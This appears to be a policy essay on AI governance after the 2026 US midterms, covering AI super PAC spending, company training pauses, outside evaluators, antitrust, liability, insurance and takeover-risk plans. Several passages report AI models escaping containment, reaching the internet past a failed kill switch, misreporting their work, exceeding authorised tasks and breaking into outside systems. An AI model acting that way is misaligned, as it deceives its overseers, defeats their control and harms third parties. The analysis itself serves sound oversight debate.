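The local votes were mostly about data centres. Forty-one measures to restrict them were on ballots in ten states, and the industry won only one, in Harwood, North Dakota. The libertarian Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) argues that this tally hides a lot of variety. Twenty-one of the measures were in Ohio, and they ranged from outright bans to extra approvals and zoning rules. Others were only advisory. That is a good reason not to treat the results as a national vote on AI, but 40 losses in 41 contests are still strong evidence that data centres are unpopular among people who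 live near them.

Opposition to data centres is connected to wider fears about AI. Two-thirds of voters told NBC that AI would harm society more than help it, and CBS News found that people who think so are more opposed to a local data centre. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Nazzaro and Frazin that data centres stand for voters' anxiety about losing their jobs and paying more for energy. People can see a data centre from the road, and its owner needs permission from a council they elect, but they have no such influence over the training of a model.

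Ynet's *תבוסה לענקיות ה-AI* (2026), an Israeli summary of a Politico investigation, describes how safety campaigners deliberately turned an abstract fear of human extinction into everyday concerns such as lost jobs, children's safety and data centres. No Democratic campaign advertisement mentioned data centres between 2020 and 2024, but 659 did in the 2026 cycle.

The strategy made AI a more prominent issue, and a senator who has just watched colleagues lose over data centres may be more willing to vote for compulsory testing. But a government can satisfy many voters who object to data centres without regulating the models. It can pause construction, make developers pay for power lines or end a tax break, and none of these measures would show whether the next model can help build a weapon. A developer could also train the same model elsewhere. Cato notes that Google has announced a $15 billion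 expansion of its data centres in Malaysia.

Some of the winners have a record on AI models themselves. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, who helped design Colorado's AI law, both won seats in the House. Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia spoke of the risk of human extinction in his victory speech. They can argue in Congress for testing and incident reporting, though few voters elected them for that alone.

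### Who spent the AI money

Two networks of super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate with candidates, were created to influence AI policy. Leading the Future, launched in August 2025, supports light regulation and a single federal standard that overrides state laws. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) lists among the network's donors the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. Public First, launched a few months later, argues for stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave about $40 million to a nonprofit in the Public First network, on condition that the money not be spent on elections, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million to Public First.

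Estimates of AI-related spending on the midterms differ widely. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) uses federal filings up to 6 November, which show $27.9 million from the industry side and $44.4 million from groups that want more regulation. *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV Profit, gives at least $54 million for Leading the Future and more than $63 million for Public First, which reported that figure itself. The filings Gage uses cover spending for or against particular candidates, so the larger totals probably include other spending. In both sets of figures, the side that wanted more regulation spent more.

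Most of the money went into primaries, in which a party's voters choose its candidate. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million for or against one candidate, Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act and was running for Congress in Manhattan. In the general election, Leading the Future spent only about $10 million, mostly on safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million unspent. Sledge found that by late October only 5% of the AI committees' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Observers he interviewed thought the committees had realised how unpopular AI had become.

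The table shows some of the races the two networks entered. It draws on Stan, Gage, NDTV Profit, Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, and Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us*.

| Race | Spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th district, Democratic primary | Leading the Future: over $8.1 million against Alex Bores. Public First: about $15 million for him | Bores lost |
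| North Carolina, Democratic House primary | Public First: over $1.6 million for Valerie Foushee | Foushee won |
| South Carolina, Senate | Groups linked to Leading the Future: $4.8 million for Republican Darline Graham | Graham lost |
| Montana 1st district | Leading the Future: $590,428 for Republican Aaron Flint | Flint lost |
| North Carolina 1st district | Leading the Future: $509,067 for Republican Laurie Buckhout in her primary | Buckhout won the primary but lost in November |
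| Florida 25th district | Leading the Future: over $300,000 for Democrat Jared Moskowitz in the primaries | Moskowitz won in November, against a Republican backed by Public First |

The South Carolina figure comes from press reports, and Gage could find only $3.2 million of it in the filings by 6 November. Filings also don't always show where money ends up. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), Leading the Future paid more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, which a watchdog says breaks federal disclosure rules.

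### What the money bought

Leading the Future backed 48 congressional candidates, of whom 41 won, and Public First backed 17, of whom ten won. These figures are better evidence of how each network chose its candidates than of its influence. A committee that backs 40 candidates who each have a 98% chance of winning and eight who each have a 50% chance can expect about 43 winners, or 90%, even if its money has no effect.

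*How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found this pattern in the record of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC that Leading the Future imitated. Fairshake claimed to have backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. By White's count, it won all 74 races where its candidate was the favourite but only ten of the 18 competitive ones, and about half of its $154.5 million went to losing candidates. Leading the Future backed two Texas Republicans who won their March primaries outright, avoiding the run-offs they would have faced with less than half the vote. Transformer concludes that those races were never close.

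Groups on the other side also have records that look better than they are. Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, which campaign against candidates they see as allies of the AI industry, claim that all eleven of their targets lost. Both counted Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, so they had only ten targets between them, nine of them Republicans in a year when Republicans lost almost everywhere. Gage herself warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from the wider swing against Republicans.

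The results are better evidence that money could not win the election for an industry candidate once voters had turned against her. Trump won South Carolina by 18 points in 2024, but Graham lost there despite the $4.8 million spent to help her. Her opponent called her "Data Center Darline". Nobody knows how large her defeat would have been without the advertisements. AI committees also accounted for only a small share of election spending, as Elon Musk alone spent more than $445 million.

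Money probably has more effect in a primary, where fewer people vote and candidates from the same party are harder to tell apart. Leading the Future can claim to have helped defeat Bores. But Public First spent almost twice as much to support him, and the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety. Even if the advertisements decided the race, a supporter of regulation still won. Bores told Sledge that the spending had served to "elevate the issue of AI". The spending also reduced support for Leading the Future on its own side. After OpenAI employees protested, Brockman dropped a plan to give a second $25 million, and the group's only named Democratic donor, Ron Conway, said he would not give again.

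These committees aim partly to influence legislators they don't spend money on. If legislators expect a costly campaign against anyone who regulates AI, many will keep quiet, and this effect won't be visible in election results. That threat looks weaker now. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, told Bloomberg that members of Congress would be more afraid of voters than of AI money. Campaign spending also doesn't guarantee lasting loyalty. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the incoming governor of Florida, who then supported state AI regulation that the committee's donors oppose.

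Access to legislators could still be worth the industry's money, because the industry only has to block a bill at one stage, while safety advocates have to get it through every stage.

### From a majority to a law

The Democrats' House majority is large enough to pass a bill without Republican votes. In the Senate, most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so the party needs support from at least four Republicans there. Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, said after the election that regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate".

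Trump can veto what Congress passes. He told an interviewer before the election that he would become "Mr. Veto" but would probably make deals "at some point". Afterwards he said that Democrats "have to come to us" because of his "total veto power", though he was open to good ideas, as Boston 25 News' *Election 2026* (2026) reports. A veto is less useful to him against bills he needs, such as the twelve spending bills Congress has to pass each year, so a measure attached to one of those is harder to reject than a measure on its own. Democrats will also control the House committee that capped the American testing institute's authorised budget at $20 million. They could raise that cap without settling any argument about licensing or preemption, but the money would still need the president's signature or a veto-proof majority.

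Democrats first have to decide who in Congress is responsible for AI. A select committee, a temporary panel that draws members from several permanent ones, could bring the subject under one body. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker in January, declined in October to rule one out. Lau and colleagues cite a Semafor report that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against it to protect their own jurisdictions. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen had backed a joint committee on AI, but on 1 December he lost the contest for party leader to Chuck Schumer, who has not given his view of the idea.

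The committee leaders' objection is partly selfish, but it is also reasonable. Their staff know the agencies and laws involved, and another panel could add hearings without producing any legislation. Democrats faced the same dispute after they won the House in 2006, when Nancy Pelosi created a select committee on climate change but the permanent committees kept the power to write bills. The new committee held hearings for four years, until Republicans took back the House and closed it. A select committee on AI could do more if its members had a deadline for sending draft bills to the permanent committees. If no single committee is responsible for AI, a bill on model testing may have to pass through the committees that handle commerce, science, homeland security and the courts, any of which can delay it.

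Congress also has little time to pass a law. Incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate Nvidia, the administration's chip licences, AI companies' safety incidents, the Justice Department and the president's business interests. Investigations do not need the president's signature, and they could uncover facts that make a law easier to pass, but they also take up the time of the members and staff who would have to negotiate it. By 2028 both parties will be busy choosing a presidential candidate.

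### The risk of becoming one party's cause

Climate policy also shows the risk of an issue becoming identified with one party. In 2008 both presidential candidates, Barack Obama and John McCain, supported a limit on greenhouse gas emissions. A year later the House voted 219 to 212 for a bill to impose one, with only eight Republicans in favour. The Senate never voted on it, and the Democrats lost the House in 2010. For years afterwards, a Republican who supported climate regulation risked a primary challenge.

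AI safety could also become a partisan issue, even though voters are not divided on it by party. Public First tried to prevent this by funding candidates from both parties, but most of the Republicans it backed in competitive races lost, with Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska the main exception. The new Congress will therefore have fewer Republicans with reason to be grateful to safety advocates. Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance want Democrats to be known as the party that stands up to the AI industry. That may win elections, but it gives Republicans less reason to provide the votes needed to pass a law. The industry's spending also leans toward Republicans. By mid-2026, a third of Leading the Future's spending had gone to opposing Democrats and none to opposing Republicans, according to Citation Needed, White's tracking project.

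The revised FRONTIER Act will be an early test, because Lori Trahan may move ahead without Jay Obernolte, her Republican co-author. She could probably win a House vote without him and might get a stronger bill. But his support would help in the Senate and the White House, where the bill is more likely to fail.

Supporters of AI risk measures still have some Republican backing to build on. Republican Nathaniel Moran, who co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act, co-chairs the new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House with Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer. The caucus had more than two dozen members by December, about one in seventeen representatives. Republican Celeste Maloy, whom Public First supported, is helping to write the SAFE AI Act, and Speaker Mike Johnson supports adding chip export restrictions to the annual defence bill. Republicans find the export restrictions easier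 to accept because they are directed at China. Restrictions on American developers will be harder for them to support, but Republican candidates have learned that being close to the industry can lose them votes. Before the election, the party's Senate campaign committee had called data centres an "anchor hanging around Husted's neck".

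## What AI companies did when no law required it

Until Congress passes a law, American developers mostly decide for themselves whether a model is too dangerous to train or release. OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work for safety reasons in the summer and autumn of 2026, apparently without a government order. A few months earlier, Anthropic had withdrawn the industry's best-known promise to stop work on safety grounds.

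### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy required the company to have matching safeguards ready if a model reached a certain level of dangerous ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic wrote that this "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models became too capable for its safety measures. In the May 2025 version, Anthropic still called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

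Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic kept its existing protections against biological and chemical misuse, but moved stronger security against the theft of model weights by foreign states to its recommendations for the industry.

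Anthropic now promises to delay a model in two situations. The first is when it has a clear lead over every competitor, and this promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes the lead is significant. The second is when all competitors with similar models can show that they have catastrophic risk under control, in which case Anthropic has to match them before going ahead. Both promises cover only "highly capable" models, which could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, leading research teams. Williams and Freund call this a very high bar in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Neither promise applies if a careless rival is close behind, even though the racing model predicts the most danger in a close race. Anthropic added in April that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit.

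Anthropic (2026) explained the change mainly as a collective action problem. If a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. The company acknowledged in the policy that this situation "has not yet arisen". It also said its danger thresholds had proved hard to apply. Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't make a strong case that they are safe, but the results don't prove they are dangerous either. Laboratory trials take so long that more powerful models are available before the trials finish. Some of the security measures needed at higher levels may also be impossible without government help.

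Anthropic's old policy depended from the start on governments finding the political will to act in time, although many people saw it as a substitute for regulation. The company had hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act too. It now admits that government action "has moved slowly" and that Washington has shifted towards competitiveness.

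Williams and Freund found that the earlier promise was weaker than it looked, because a footnote let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same level of danger without equivalent protection. They also argue that the promise gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it could trigger an expensive pause. They prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep, but they worry that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

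Many critics think Anthropic broke its word, as thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by Holden Karnofsky, who led the policy's rewrite, one person recalls Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Karnofsky replies that he always expected such policies to work by leading to regulation. A harder objection to answer, also from the comments, is that a company has not committed itself to anything if it can change the commitment at any time. Anthropic can change its policy with its board's approval, which it could not do with a statute.

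### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI's first pause followed the Hugging Face intrusion. On 20 July it shut down a service it used for training, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. Then, for two weeks, it stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on the latest models it meant to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, also attributes the pause to early evidence that the company's coming model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities.

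Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that other research and work on customer products continued during the pause. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer than two weeks and restarted it on 28 August. The company itself judged when its safeguards were good enough to resume. The safeguards include new monitoring, which OpenAI estimates uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

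The second pause began after an internal research model found a gap in OpenAI's network filtering on 20 September and gained limited internet access. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) adds that the company's kill switch failed. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models, then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws, tightened its network restrictions and improved its shutdown systems.

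The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI resumed training on 1 October. The company did not announce this until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*. For those three weeks, a legislator or rival who had read about the pause could reasonably have believed it was still in force.

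OpenAI also said on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. In internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done, and it went beyond its authorised tasks without asking. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). OpenAI set no date for a later release and said it would work on the safety of future, more capable models instead. The decision was costly, but customers dislike a model that misreports its work, so OpenAI also had some commercial reason to withhold it.

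Anthropic also showed restraint after a similar failure. At the end of July it disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations during badly configured cybersecurity tests. In a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. METR, the nonprofit that studied the Hugging Face intrusion, has been investigating the breaches, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

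These episodes show that companies will sometimes accept delay without a legal order. But each training pause came after a model had escaped its limits, and outsiders could do little to check any of the pauses. METR and Redwood Research each had a researcher inside OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August, during part of the first disruption, but they were there to review OpenAI's monitoring system, not to confirm that training had stopped.

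### When a rival does not stop

Suppose two developers are each deciding whether to pause. Pausing costs each of them $1 billion in delayed sales if both pause, but costs a developer that pauses alone $5 billion. Each developer's pause also saves each of them $3 billion in expected losses, because an accident at either would bring lawsuits and restrictions for the whole industry. A developer that pauses alone therefore loses $2 billion overall, but if both pause, each gains $5 billion.

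Whether both companies pause depends on what one could gain by carrying on while its rival stops. It would still get the $3 billion benefit of the rival's caution, plus any customers it took. If those customers were worth less than $2 billion, it would do better to pause too, and would only need reliable evidence that the rival had stopped. Above that amount, it would do better to cheat, and only a penalty could make pausing the better choice. With two companies, much of what one loses by pausing goes to the other, so the temptation to cheat may be large.

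Outside evaluators could supply the evidence. They cannot supply the penalty unless a contract or a law gives their findings consequences.

### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a call for restraint that proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the industry's pace and seeking cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with him and promised to match the commitment, and Elon Musk posted that "Dario is right". Of the three steps, placing evaluators has made the most visible progress since, probably because a company can admit them without waiting for anyone else.

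In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company laptops and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that METR cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions but cannot veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing what it covers. This was a concession, because Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

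Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the company's assessment of biological and chemical risks, needs approval to publish. Anthropic is also paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, although the two already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide cites an open letter in which evaluators argue that anyone assessing a developer should have no other significant business with it.

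OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. The four organisations will examine questions such as whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers and whether its monitoring would notice. Apollo will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say that it refused.

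The new agreements have better terms than the summer pilot. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, METR and Redwood gave OpenAI a 61-page report but could publish only a broad summary, without revealing what OpenAI had redacted. But thezvi argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the new agreements fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised.

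Companies have a legitimate reason for some limits, since an evaluator could carry trade secrets to a rival. But the limits weaken the evaluators' independence, because the details a company most wants to protect may be the ones that explain a danger. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the examiners whom regulators station permanently in large banks. Unlike a bank, however, an AI company can send its evaluators away by declining to renew a four-month agreement.

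### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised to maintain internal safety controls, hire outside auditors and make a board committee responsible for oversight. An advantage of the accord is that a company paying for an audit knows its rivals have promised to do the same.

President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. He said he would appoint someone to oversee it, though an overseer without legal powers could not force a company to open its records or punish it for skipping an audit. The Federal Trade Commission might treat a broken promise as a deceptive practice, but that would enforce a safety standard only indirectly.

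The accord may also have made a weaker promise more acceptable. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying its November agreements support its commitments under the accord, which it describes as "independent assessments of our safety controls". OpenAI did not mention Altman's pledge, and thezvi suspects the company is retreating from it. OpenAI also faced other pressures, including a lawsuit California filed the same week over what its attorney general called 80 incidents showing a "loss of control".

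### Antitrust limits on slowing down together

A company can lawfully pause development by itself, but agreeing with a competitor to pause may break the Sherman Act, the 1890 American antitrust law that bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat a bare agreement between competitors to limit output as illegal without asking whether it did any good. They could see a promise between two developers to delay their next models as such an agreement, and customers who sued successfully could recover three times their losses.

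Good intentions are a weak defence in an antitrust case. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The society had argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court held that a company or profession cannot justify a restraint on competition by arguing that competition itself is dangerous. The government also has reason to be suspicious of companies that slow technology down together. In 1969 the Justice Department sued American carmakers for conspiring to delay pollution controls, and they settled.

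Antitrust law allows AI developers to cooperate in ways that do not set the industry's pace. They can usually share accident reports and write common testing standards, as long as they do not use these as a cover for excluding rivals or limiting output. They can also lobby together for a law that slows everyone down. If they wanted to agree on a pace directly, they could ask the Justice Department how it would view the plan, or ask Congress for an exemption like the one it gave companies that share warnings about cyberattacks. The White House's approval alone would not make an agreement legal. Companies would therefore probably need the government's help before they could use a joint pause as a substitute for government action.

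### Why companies ask for rules

Several developers have asked for binding law. Anthropic circulated a draft bill and wrote in its scaling policy that outside bodies should judge the safety of all frontier developers. In *Pacing our model development*, OpenAI calls for amending California's SB 53 to require companies to monitor models for serious incidents during training. An OpenAI spokesperson told the Wall Street Journal that rules should cover the whole industry "and not just one company", according to Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*.

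A sceptic would say that a company risks little by asking for regulation that Congress is unlikely to pass, and that a company that helps write the rules can make them easy for itself and expensive for smaller rivals. It may also get stricter state laws removed in exchange. The charitable explanation is that developers want to be more careful but cannot afford to do it alone. In the example above, a law requiring both companies to pause would leave each $5 billion better off, so even a selfish company could sincerely want one.

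Companies would make the same public statements under either explanation, so their spending and the details of their proposals are better evidence. Anthropic donated to the Public First network and drafted a bill that would let the government block Anthropic's own models. Both actions favour the charitable explanation, even though the bill would also limit state law. OpenAI's record is more mixed, because its blueprint would not give the testing institute a veto and its president helped to fund Leading the Future.

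The monitoring duty that OpenAI wants in California fits both explanations. OpenAI already pays for such monitoring, so the duty would cost it little and could force its competitors to spend more. Legislators could adopt the duty without deciding which motive is real, because it would also stop OpenAI from switching off its own monitoring to save money.

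## Plans that assume little help from government

Companies that ask for a law may not get one in time, so some safety researchers estimate how much government help is likely and work out the best plan for each case. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research set out a widely used version of this approach in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* in October 2025. His plans address the risk of takeover by misaligned AI, meaning AI systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend and escape human control.

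### Greenblatt's four plans

Under Plan A, which needs the most political will, governments reach a strong international agreement that ends most of the racing, and developers spend years on safety while AI advances slowly. Plan B has no such agreement, but the US government treats its companies' lead over foreign rivals as a top security priority and helps extend it. This gives the companies perhaps one to three years to work on safety.

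In Plan C, the leading company gets no serious help from government but is willing to give up much of its lead to make its models safer. The *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap*, a summary of rough research notes by Greenblatt and a colleague, assumes this lead is between one and twelve months. In Plan D, which is closest to the present situation, the leading company does not take the danger seriously in practice, and only a few of its employees do.

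Greenblatt tentatively put the chance of an AI takeover at about 45% under Plan D and 7% under Plan A, a relative reduction of 84%. By July 2026 he had raised the Plan A estimate to about 19% and left the Plan D estimate unchanged, which lowers the relative reduction to 58%.

The size of that revision shows how uncertain the estimates are. No AI takeover has ever happened, so the figures can't be based on past frequency. They rest on one researcher's judgement of how likely advanced AI is to turn against its developers, how much safety work extra time would allow and how well people would use that time. The roadmap notes describe takeover as "arguably the most likely outcome" of Plan C. This is hard to reconcile with the 45% estimate of takeover risk for the less careful Plan D, though the most likely of several outcomes can have a probability below one half.

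The figures also don't isolate the effect of political will. Governments might agree to Plan A only if the danger had become obvious early, and a danger that is obvious early may be easier to fix, which could explain part of the gap between 45% and 7%. The estimates still show that Greenblatt, who works on technical safety, expects politics to make a very large difference.

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a detailed version of Plan A, which its *AI 2040* describes as a recommendation rather than a prediction. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains how a deal could work between two governments that expect each other to cheat. The United States and China would first take joint control of the supply of new AI chips. They would trace existing chips through manufacturers' sales records, then move them to data centres that both sides could inspect.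 The group estimates that this would account for 98.5% of chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

The group behind the plan gives something like it a 5 to 20% chance of happening, according to the interview summary by Rodriguez and Cox (2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, puts the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if that happens. If the group is right, the world will most likely have to rely on one of the other plans.

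### Ten people inside a careless company

In *Ten people on the inside* (2025), Buck Shlegeris, also of Redwood Research, considers what could be done under Plan D. He imagines about ten employees worried about misalignment at a company that talks about AI risk but does little about it. Like many start-ups, the company lets staff pursue their own initiatives, so the ten have some freedom. But they have little influence, and management will tolerate them only while that is easier than firing them.

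Their safeguards therefore have to use few resources. Shlegeris sometimes imagines the group having 3% of the company's computing power. The safeguards also can't slow the company's engineers down, or the company will remove them. Within those limits, the group could gather evidence of danger to persuade its colleagues, make it harder for a model to escape, and try to build a model trustworthy enough to take over some of the safety research.

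People outside the company could help by designing methods that the group can adopt with little money or effort. If the careless company is ahead, a careful rival might do more good by developing safeguards that company can copy than by protecting its own weaker models.

Several commenters on the essay think Shlegeris is too optimistic. One argued that almost every useful safeguard changes somebody's work, with the likely exception of monitoring that reviews a model's actions afterwards without delaying anyone. The same commenter guessed that the group would get about 0.3% of the computing power. Others pointed out that the company could stop hiring people with these worries, or move its most advanced work to a small secret team.

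Even monitoring can take a lot of computing power, however. If it used about 20% as much as the activity it monitored, as OpenAI estimates for its own system, a 3% budget would cover 15% of the company's computing, and a 0.3% budget would cover 1.5%. Ten people would still be much better than none, because they could catch mistakes that management would be glad to hear about, but they could not stop a release that management wanted.

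### Liability for a harm nobody can pay for

Liability makes a company pay for the damage it does, which can give a careless company a reason to be careful even if no official understands its technology. But liability still depends on the state, because a court has to decide who caused the harm and make the company pay, and either step can fail. If an attacker used models from two developers, for example, each could blame the other. Strict liability, which Paul Ohm asked the Senate to consider, would spare victims from proving carelessness, but they would still have to prove that the company caused the harm.

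Liability also deters less when the harm exceeds what the company owns. Suppose a developer with $100 billion in assets has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage, and a safeguard costing $200 million a year would remove the risk. The safeguard prevents an expected loss of $1 billion a year, so it is worth its cost to society. But the developer can lose only its $100 billion, an expected loss of $100 million a year, so it saves money by going without the safeguard.

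In general, liability makes the safeguard worth buying only if

p × min(H, A) > C

where p is the yearly probability of the accident, H is the harm, A is the company's assets and C is the yearly cost of the safeguard. Once H exceeds A, making the accident ten times worse does not change the company's calculation at all. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A high share price doesn't solve it, because the shares would probably collapse after the disaster.

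The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed a partial remedy: awarding punitive damages after smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. The company would pay for the risk it took while it still had money. This is the best argument for relying on liability, since AI may well cause such accidents before it causes a disaster. But a judge would have to estimate the probability of a disaster that did not happen, and the US Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation for the actual harm. That limit would keep the award small after an accident that did little damage, like the Hugging Face intrusion.

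### What insurers can add

Compulsory insurance increases the amount at stake. The table shows how the calculation would change if the law made the same developer buy $150 billion of cover. Without the safeguard, the insurer would expect to pay out $150 million a year, so it could lower the premium by up to that amount if the developer installed the safeguard.

| Who bears the loss | Most they can lose | Expected yearly loss | Worth spending $200 million? |
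|---|---|---|---|
| Society | $1 trillion | $1 billion | Yes |
| Developer alone | $100 billion | $100 million | No |
| Developer and insurer | $250 billion | $250 million | Yes, if the premium reflects the safeguard |

The last row shows that insurance can work without covering the whole loss. But few insurers could pay a claim of that size. The world's reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, had roughly $700 billion in capital in 2024, and that money also has to cover hurricanes and earthquakes. A government would need to make developers buy the insurance and use solvency rules to stop insurers from selling cheap policies they could not honour.

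Insurers are good at reducing familiar risks. From 1866 the Hartford Steam Boiler company inspected the boilers it insured, and boilers exploded often enough for it to learn which precautions worked. Insurers have no comparable record of AI catastrophes, so they would have to guess at the premium or exclude such catastrophes from their policies. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many insurers stopped covering terrorism until Congress promised in 2002 to share the losses.

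Nuclear power is the closest precedent for insuring a catastrophe. Since 1957, American law has required reactor operators to carry insurance, and they now share a pool of about $16 billion. The law also caps their liability at that amount and leaves Congress to decide how to handle larger losses. In the worst AI scenarios, even a government guarantee would be worth little, because there might be no working courts and few people left to make a claim.

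### Private auditors and whistleblowers

An auditor can find a problem before anyone is hurt, but needs protection from the company that pays for the audit. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this in Gujarat, India, for *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). Factories there usually chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. In a two-year experiment, some factories instead had randomly assigned auditors, who were paid from a central pool. Other inspectors rechecked some of their readings. The auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories polluted less.

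The experiment is encouraging for private auditing, but the improvement depended on a public authority that could change how auditors got their work. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) finds the same dependence in two leading proposals for privately run AI oversight, one by Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, and the other by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark. Both need a competent government office to license the private regulators, or to remove bad ones. A government that can't test frontier models itself might still manage this, since checking an auditor's methods and finances takes less computing power. But it would need experts who can tell a thorough evaluation from a superficial one.

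Whistleblowing is the last resort for the ten people in Shlegeris's scenario, but the law protects fewer whistleblowers than one might expect. California's SB 53 protects disclosures about catastrophic risk only when they come from employees whose job is to assess, manage or address that risk. An engineer on another team who noticed something alarming might have to rely on general employment law, which protects reports of lawbreaking, and releasing a dangerous model is often legal. EU law has the same gap.

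A bill from Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, would protect anyone who tells a suitable agency about a "substantial and specific" danger to the public, even if the company has broken no law. Railroad workers already have similar protection. If the bill passed, a court or labour agency would still have to enforce the protection, and the agency that received the warning would have to understand it and be willing to act. An employee can go to a journalist instead, as some former OpenAI staff have done, but journalists have no authority to order a company to stop.

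### Storing capacity for later

A government that does not want to regulate AI now can still prepare to regulate it well later. Winter and Bullock call this strategy radical optionality. They argue that nobody can yet predict which rules advanced AI will need, but that an agency takes years to hire experts and learn to handle secret information. A government that waits until the danger is unmistakable will probably act too late or too harshly.

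They would therefore avoid burdensome rules for now and spend heavily on preparation. The government would collect confidential reports from developers, establish the American testing institute in law and give it more money. It would also hire more experts than its current work requires and keep a reserve of private specialists to call on in an emergency. The burden on companies could be small. They estimate that the reporting rule the Commerce Department proposed during Biden's presidency would have required about five companies to each send an email every few months.

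Winter and Bullock say governments should be willing to spend almost without limit on these measures, because even a 5% chance of improving the outcome would justify the money. This is a good answer to someone who thinks $100 million a year is too much for a testing institute. It is less helpful for choosing between measures, since nearly any plausible measure would pass the same test, and they would all need the same few specialists.

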